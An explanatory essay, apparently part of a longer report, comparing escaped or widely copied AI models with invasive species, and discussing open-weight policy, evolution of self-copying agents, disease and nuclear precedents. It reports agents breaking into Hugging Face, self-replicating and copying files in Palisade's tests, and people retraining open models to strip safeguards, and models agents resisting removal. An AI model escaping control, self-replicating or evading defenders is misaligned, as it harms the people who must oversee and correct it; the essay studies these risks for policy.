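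Even if some AI agents are certain to escape, it is uncertain how many will, when, and how capable they will be. Each of these affects whether people could still remove them, so developers and governments have good reason to keep trying to prevent escapes while others prepare for the ones that happen.

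## Where does the comparison with invasive species fail?

The comparison fails most badly because many people want AI models to spread. A government that stops developers from publishing weights takes away something many people use, whereas almost nobody wants the zebra mussels it keeps out of a lake. AI also differs in how it spreads, what it needs to survive and how people can defend against it, and some of these differences make defence easier.

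### How AI systems spread and survive

Mussels in a suitable lake breed on their own, but model weights spread only when a person or an agent copies them. This helps regulators, because laws and website rules can influence the people who do the copying, and a model that nobody wants will not spread. Most other differences make regulators' work harder. Copying costs almost nothing and works over any distance, without the barriers that stop many species, such as seas, cold winters and a shortage of mates.

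Running agents can also learn in ways that mussels can't. A mussel population adapts over generations, through chance mutations. An agent can notice that a method has failed, plan a different one and leave notes that other agents can use at once. Bacteria share abilities in a similar way when they pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest an AI system could work out what abilities it needs to survive, then find code that provides them. Such learning mostly makes defenders' work harder, although the notes that OpenAI's agents left on public wikis also exposed them.

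AI's dependence on hardware gives defenders an advantage they lack against invasive species. A mussel filters its food from the water, but a running model needs chips and electricity, which their owner can switch off. According to The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, Müller and colleagues accept that AI systems still depend on people for their upkeep. The advantage will shrink if small models keep improving, because they could run on devices such as TV boxes, which few people monitor.

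People can also patch computers. Foresters need decades to breed an ash tree that resists a new beetle, whereas a software company can repair a flaw on millions of machines. But the repair has to reach those machines, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, which examines attacks on flaws that already have a fix, found that fixes for Firefox, a browser that updates itself, took a median of 19 days to reach users in a new release. Fixes for business software typically take many weeks or months. In *a year to fix security*, the programmer jyn argues that AI models can now find and repair flaws faster than people can, so the hard part is getting the repairs installed. The organisations slowest to install repairs therefore gain the least from patching.

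A leaked model may also be overtaken by better ones, whereas zebra mussels are as harmful today as they were in 1988. The UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking at the time of its tests, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. For models released in the first nine months of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI (2026), the US government centre that tests AI models, also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability comparable to that of a closed model released four months earlier.

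A thief who steals the best closed model therefore gets a lead of about half a year over people who download a free one. After that the theft matters much less, but only because everyone can get the same abilities. An old model also keeps all its abilities. Defenders can repair the software flaws it can find, but if it could help someone make a dangerous virus, that help would be just as useful after better models were released.

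### The case for open weights

In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the campaign began after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that nearly matched the best American models at a much lower cost.

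People who download a model can run it on their own computers, retrain it and combine it with others, and they usually pay less than they would for a closed model. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is about power. If only a few companies control the best models, they decide who may use them and on what terms.

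Open models also help defenders, as GLM-5.2 did when closed models refused to analyse the July break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the work took hours instead of days, and that none of the stolen passwords in the logs had to leave the company's computers. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Another expert, Papadatos, calls that claim overstated, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The incident shows that defenders need a model that will read attack code. A closed developer could also provide one to companies it has vetted, but they would need approval before the attack and would still have to send their logs to an outsider.

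Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, makes a broader case for wide access. Saxe argues that defenders outnumber attackers, own more chips and can check their software before they release it, while skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation, so AI adds less to their abilities. Most of this supports wide access to closed models, which Saxe also recommends and whose developers can watch for abuse. It supports publishing weights less strongly because, as Saxe points out, attackers can strip the safety training from an open model and train the model further for hacking.

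The release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 tested these claims. Nathan Lambert, who has long defended open models, wrote in early October that the world would have been more or less fine even if Claude Mythos Preview had leaked in April, since little seemed to have changed after GLM-5.3 reached a similar level. There were so many reports of critical software flaws later that month that people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his claim but admits he is nervous about it and now doubts that "fine" was the right word.

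Lambert's main reason is that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could copy files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page. The number of reported flaws isn't conclusive evidence either, because it also rises when defenders search harder.

### The case against release

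The most serious argument against publishing weights is that nobody can take them back. A company that discovers a dangerous use of its hosted model can block it the same day, but a developer that publishes weights has to anticipate every dangerous use before release.

In an invented example, publishing a model would bring $1 billion of benefits a year for five years, with a 2% chance that somebody uses it to do $100 billion of damage. Publishing now is worth $3 billion on average, which is $5 billion of benefits minus $2 billion of expected damage. If a year of testing would reveal the danger, waiting is worth about $3.9 billion, because the developer gives up one year of benefits but avoids the damage. If the benefits were $3 billion a year, publishing at once would be better. The argument for waiting depends on how much damage testing could prevent, and nobody has good figures for that.

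Safeguards built into an open model don't last long. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately retrained to remove them. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data makes a model roughly ten times as hard to retrain for harm, but the protection still lasts only a few dozen to a couple of hundred steps of retraining. Casper reports that people who make sexual images of children already prefer open models because they can run them at home with little chance of moderation.

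Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries more about authoritarian governments building the most powerful AI than about misuse of open models, but he sees a particular danger in biology. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he argued that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing a defence would take years. That would reverse the advantage Saxe sees for defenders in software. Amodei does not want to ban open weights, and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and The Next Web quotes a critic who thinks its refusal to sign the industry letter had more to do with business than safety. But the argument about biology doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives, and tests could show whether a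 model has the ability he fears.

Developers have options between publishing a model and keeping it closed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several levels of openness, with a risk assessment to decide which level suits each model. Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3, at first letting only selected security partners use the model, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai published the weights soon afterwards, so the partners had only a short head start.

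### Garden plants and pets

Some of the worst invasive species were also popular. European nurseries sold Japanese knotweed as an ornamental plant in the nineteenth century, long before it began damaging pavements, and Florida's pythons were first kept there as pets. These species are a better comparison for open weights than the mussel, because buyers and sellers benefited while other people paid for the damage.

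When people want a species, governments often regulate how it is kept instead of banning it. House cats kill many native birds, and Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* calls them only partly domesticated because most roam and choose their own mates. Some Australian councils require owners to register and neuter their cats and keep them on their own property. Oregon bans the sale of ordinary butterfly bush but allows approved varieties that produce almost no seed. A hosted model resembles these varieties because customers can use it but can't spread it.

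A gardener who can't buy knotweed can plant something else that looks just as good, but someone who can't download a model has to accept a company's prices, rules and monitoring. Seger wants to avoid this concentration of power. People can also use models to defend against other models or to hurt someone, whereas knotweed doesn't control other weeds and hardly anyone plants it to do harm. The benefits and possible harms of AI are both much larger. Australia's 49-question plant screening rejects or delays about 16 harmless species for every weed it stops, and a similar error rate would be hard to defend for models. But only a handful of models near the frontier come out each year, so testers could examine each one far more closely than Australia screens plants.

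### Would escaped AI evolve?

Invasive species can evolve after they arrive, and escaped agents might too. Müller and colleagues describe two ways AI systems could evolve in their April 2026 paper. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide which systems to copy, much as farmers decide which cows to breed. In an "ecosystem" scenario, systems copy themselves in an open environment, and those that spread best become the most common.

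*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, mainly warns that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction favours whatever can escape it. It compares this to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics.

Suppose there are a million agents, one in a thousand of which is resistant to the defenders' methods, and each agent makes two copies of itself every round. The defenders remove 90% of ordinary agents each round but only 50% of resistant ones.

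| Round | Ordinary agents | Resistant agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 999,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 299,700 | 1,500 | 301,200 |
| 3 | 26,973 | 3,375 | 30,348 |
| 5 | 2,428 | 7,594 | 10,022 |
| 7 | 218 | 17,086 | 17,304 |

The defenders reduce the population by 99% over five rounds, but it then starts to grow again, and nearly all of it is resistant.

Resistance evolves this way only if agents differ from each other and pass the differences on. Weight files are copied exactly, so they don't evolve unless somebody alters them, but agents that rewrite their own notes and code could evolve. Control also doesn't have to be perfect. Health workers eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everybody. If the defenders in the example removed 70% of the resistant agents each round instead of 50%, their number would fall by 10% a round until they died out, unless an even more resistant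 kind appeared first.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry answered the paper in July in the same journal, in a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*. In the longer essay behind it, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he argues that AI is domesticated because people control its reproduction, and that they mostly select for obedience. Müller and colleagues had pointed to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites itself, as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that it still has to pass coding tests that people chose, and that the results largely determine which versions produce offspring.

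Müller and colleagues object that anyone can copy and alter an open-weight model. Boudry takes this to mean only that there are many breeders, as there were for medieval crops and dogs. The 7,000 models without safeguards fit this view. Their makers removed the refusals so that the models would do whatever the user asks, which makes them more obedient. Their obedience is not very comforting, because some breeders want to do harm.

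A bigger weakness in Boudry's argument is that controlling an animal's reproduction does not control its behaviour. A farmer who chooses which cows a bull mates with can still be gored by it. Similarly, OpenAI had started every agent that broke into Hugging Face, but that did not prevent the break-in.

Boudry also doubts that selecting for intelligence makes AI harder to control, since chess programs became far better than any human without becoming less obedient. But skill at chess doesn't help a program escape. Developers do select for the skills that helped Claude models copy files and set up servers in Palisade's tests, so better models are more able to escape, even if they are no more likely to try.

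The biologist Paul Rainey supports Boudry's view of present systems, writing in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) that today's language models change through retraining and do not reproduce independently. But he also describes cancers that spread from one animal to another, such as the facial tumours of Tasmanian devils. The ancestors of these cancer cells were part of an animal's body, which controls its cells far more closely than any farmer controls a herd. Such escapes are rare, but they show that close control in the past does not guarantee control later.

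According to The Brighter Side, the original April paper acknowledged that no known agent could fully replicate itself. Palisade reported its chain of copies in May, although people had told those agents to spread. In their July reply, Müller and colleagues cite Palisade's result and invoke the precautionary principle, which means acting against a grave threat before the evidence is complete. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that the principle leaves out what people lose when they give up a technology, and blames the principle for deaths from air pollution that nuclear power would have avoided.

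Boudry nevertheless expects some AI to go feral eventually. He predicts a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. That reasoning doesn't fit invasive species well. The brown tree snake reached Guam around the end of the Second World War and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds, which had not evolved alongside such a predator. Whether computer networks would do better depends on how quickly people repair them.

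Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so their dispute over timing matters less than it seems. A ban has to come before the first release to do much good. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest how regulators could tell that a system is close to evolving without a breeder. Regulators would check whether it can start new copies of itself, whether changes to its instructions, memory or code persist, what produces those changes, what rewards some versions over others, and whether it can reach outside services such as cloud computing. A system that combined all five could evolve on its own.

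### Objections to the word "invasive"

Some ecologists dislike the language of invasion even for plants and animals. Critics have accused campaigners against non-native species of xenophobia. The American ecologist Daniel Simberloff answered in 2003 that the charge was unfair, because the campaigners say they want to prevent environmental damage and should be believed. Undark's *Invasion Metaphors in Conservation Biology Pose Real-World Risk* notes that Simberloff also described how the Nazis campaigned against non-native plants and linked this to their persecution of people. His answer defends the motives of most people who control invasive species today, but others can still borrow their vocabulary. The article cites a study of British nationalist newspapers that used the topic of invasive species to stir up feeling against migrants before the Brexit vote.

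The dispute returned in 2025, when a group of scientists wrote in *Biological Reviews* that comparing invasions with human migration could be fruitful. Others replied in *BioScience* that the comparison was bad science and open to political abuse. Laura Meyerson, who co-wrote the reply, told Undark that invasion science treats people only as the ones who introduce organisms.

Cynthia Taylor and Bryan Dewsbury argued in 2018 that military language about invasive species mixes facts with values and encourages warlike responses. For AI, the invasion metaphor could also make an escape sound like a natural event, even though a company built the system and chose how to guard it.

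Origin is the part of the definition of an invasive species that matters least for AI. A model has no native range, and its danger depends on what it can do and who has it. In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. As Amodei pointed out, a ban would not stop criminals from using them. A model's origin may still matter if its developer has a motive to hide something in it, but then inspectors should check models from every country for hidden behaviour.

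### Infectious disease as a precedent

Epidemics are a better guide than mussels to agents that break into computers. A virus spreads within days or weeks, it evolves, and it needs hosts that are not immune. Immunity is the closest biological match for patching. An outbreak shrinks once enough people are immune, and the formula for that share also gives the share of a pest population that managers have to remove. If each agent would otherwise copy itself to three more machines, patching just over two-thirds of the vulnerable machines would make the number of agents fall. This assumes that agents try machines at random. If they searched for unpatched machines, defenders would have to patch a larger share.

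Smallpox is also a good parallel for stored weights. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, but laboratories in the United States and Russia still keep the virus. Public health is a weaker parallel for publishing weights. Almost everyone wants to avoid smallpox, so health officials can count on most people's help in stopping an outbreak, whereas many of the people who spread a model think they are doing good.

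### Nuclear weapons as a precedent

Nuclear non-proliferation is a closer precedent than invasive species control for preventing the theft of model weights and controlling chips. Only a few organisations have the most powerful models, just as only a few states have nuclear weapons, and those that want them go to great lengths to get them. Non-proliferation has also worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but there are still only nine.

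Much of that success comes from how hard plutonium and enriched uranium are to make. Inspectors can weigh these materials, and they treat about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, since few companies can make them and officials can count them. Amodei argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. But he acknowledges that developers can partly get around this through distillation, which takes far fewer chips because it trains a model on a better model's answers.

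The weights of the largest models are roughly like the design of a bomb, which is easy to copy but useless to someone who can't get the plutonium. These models run only on equipment that few people own. Small models, however, can run on a personal computer, so controls on chips can do little about them once developers have published the weights.
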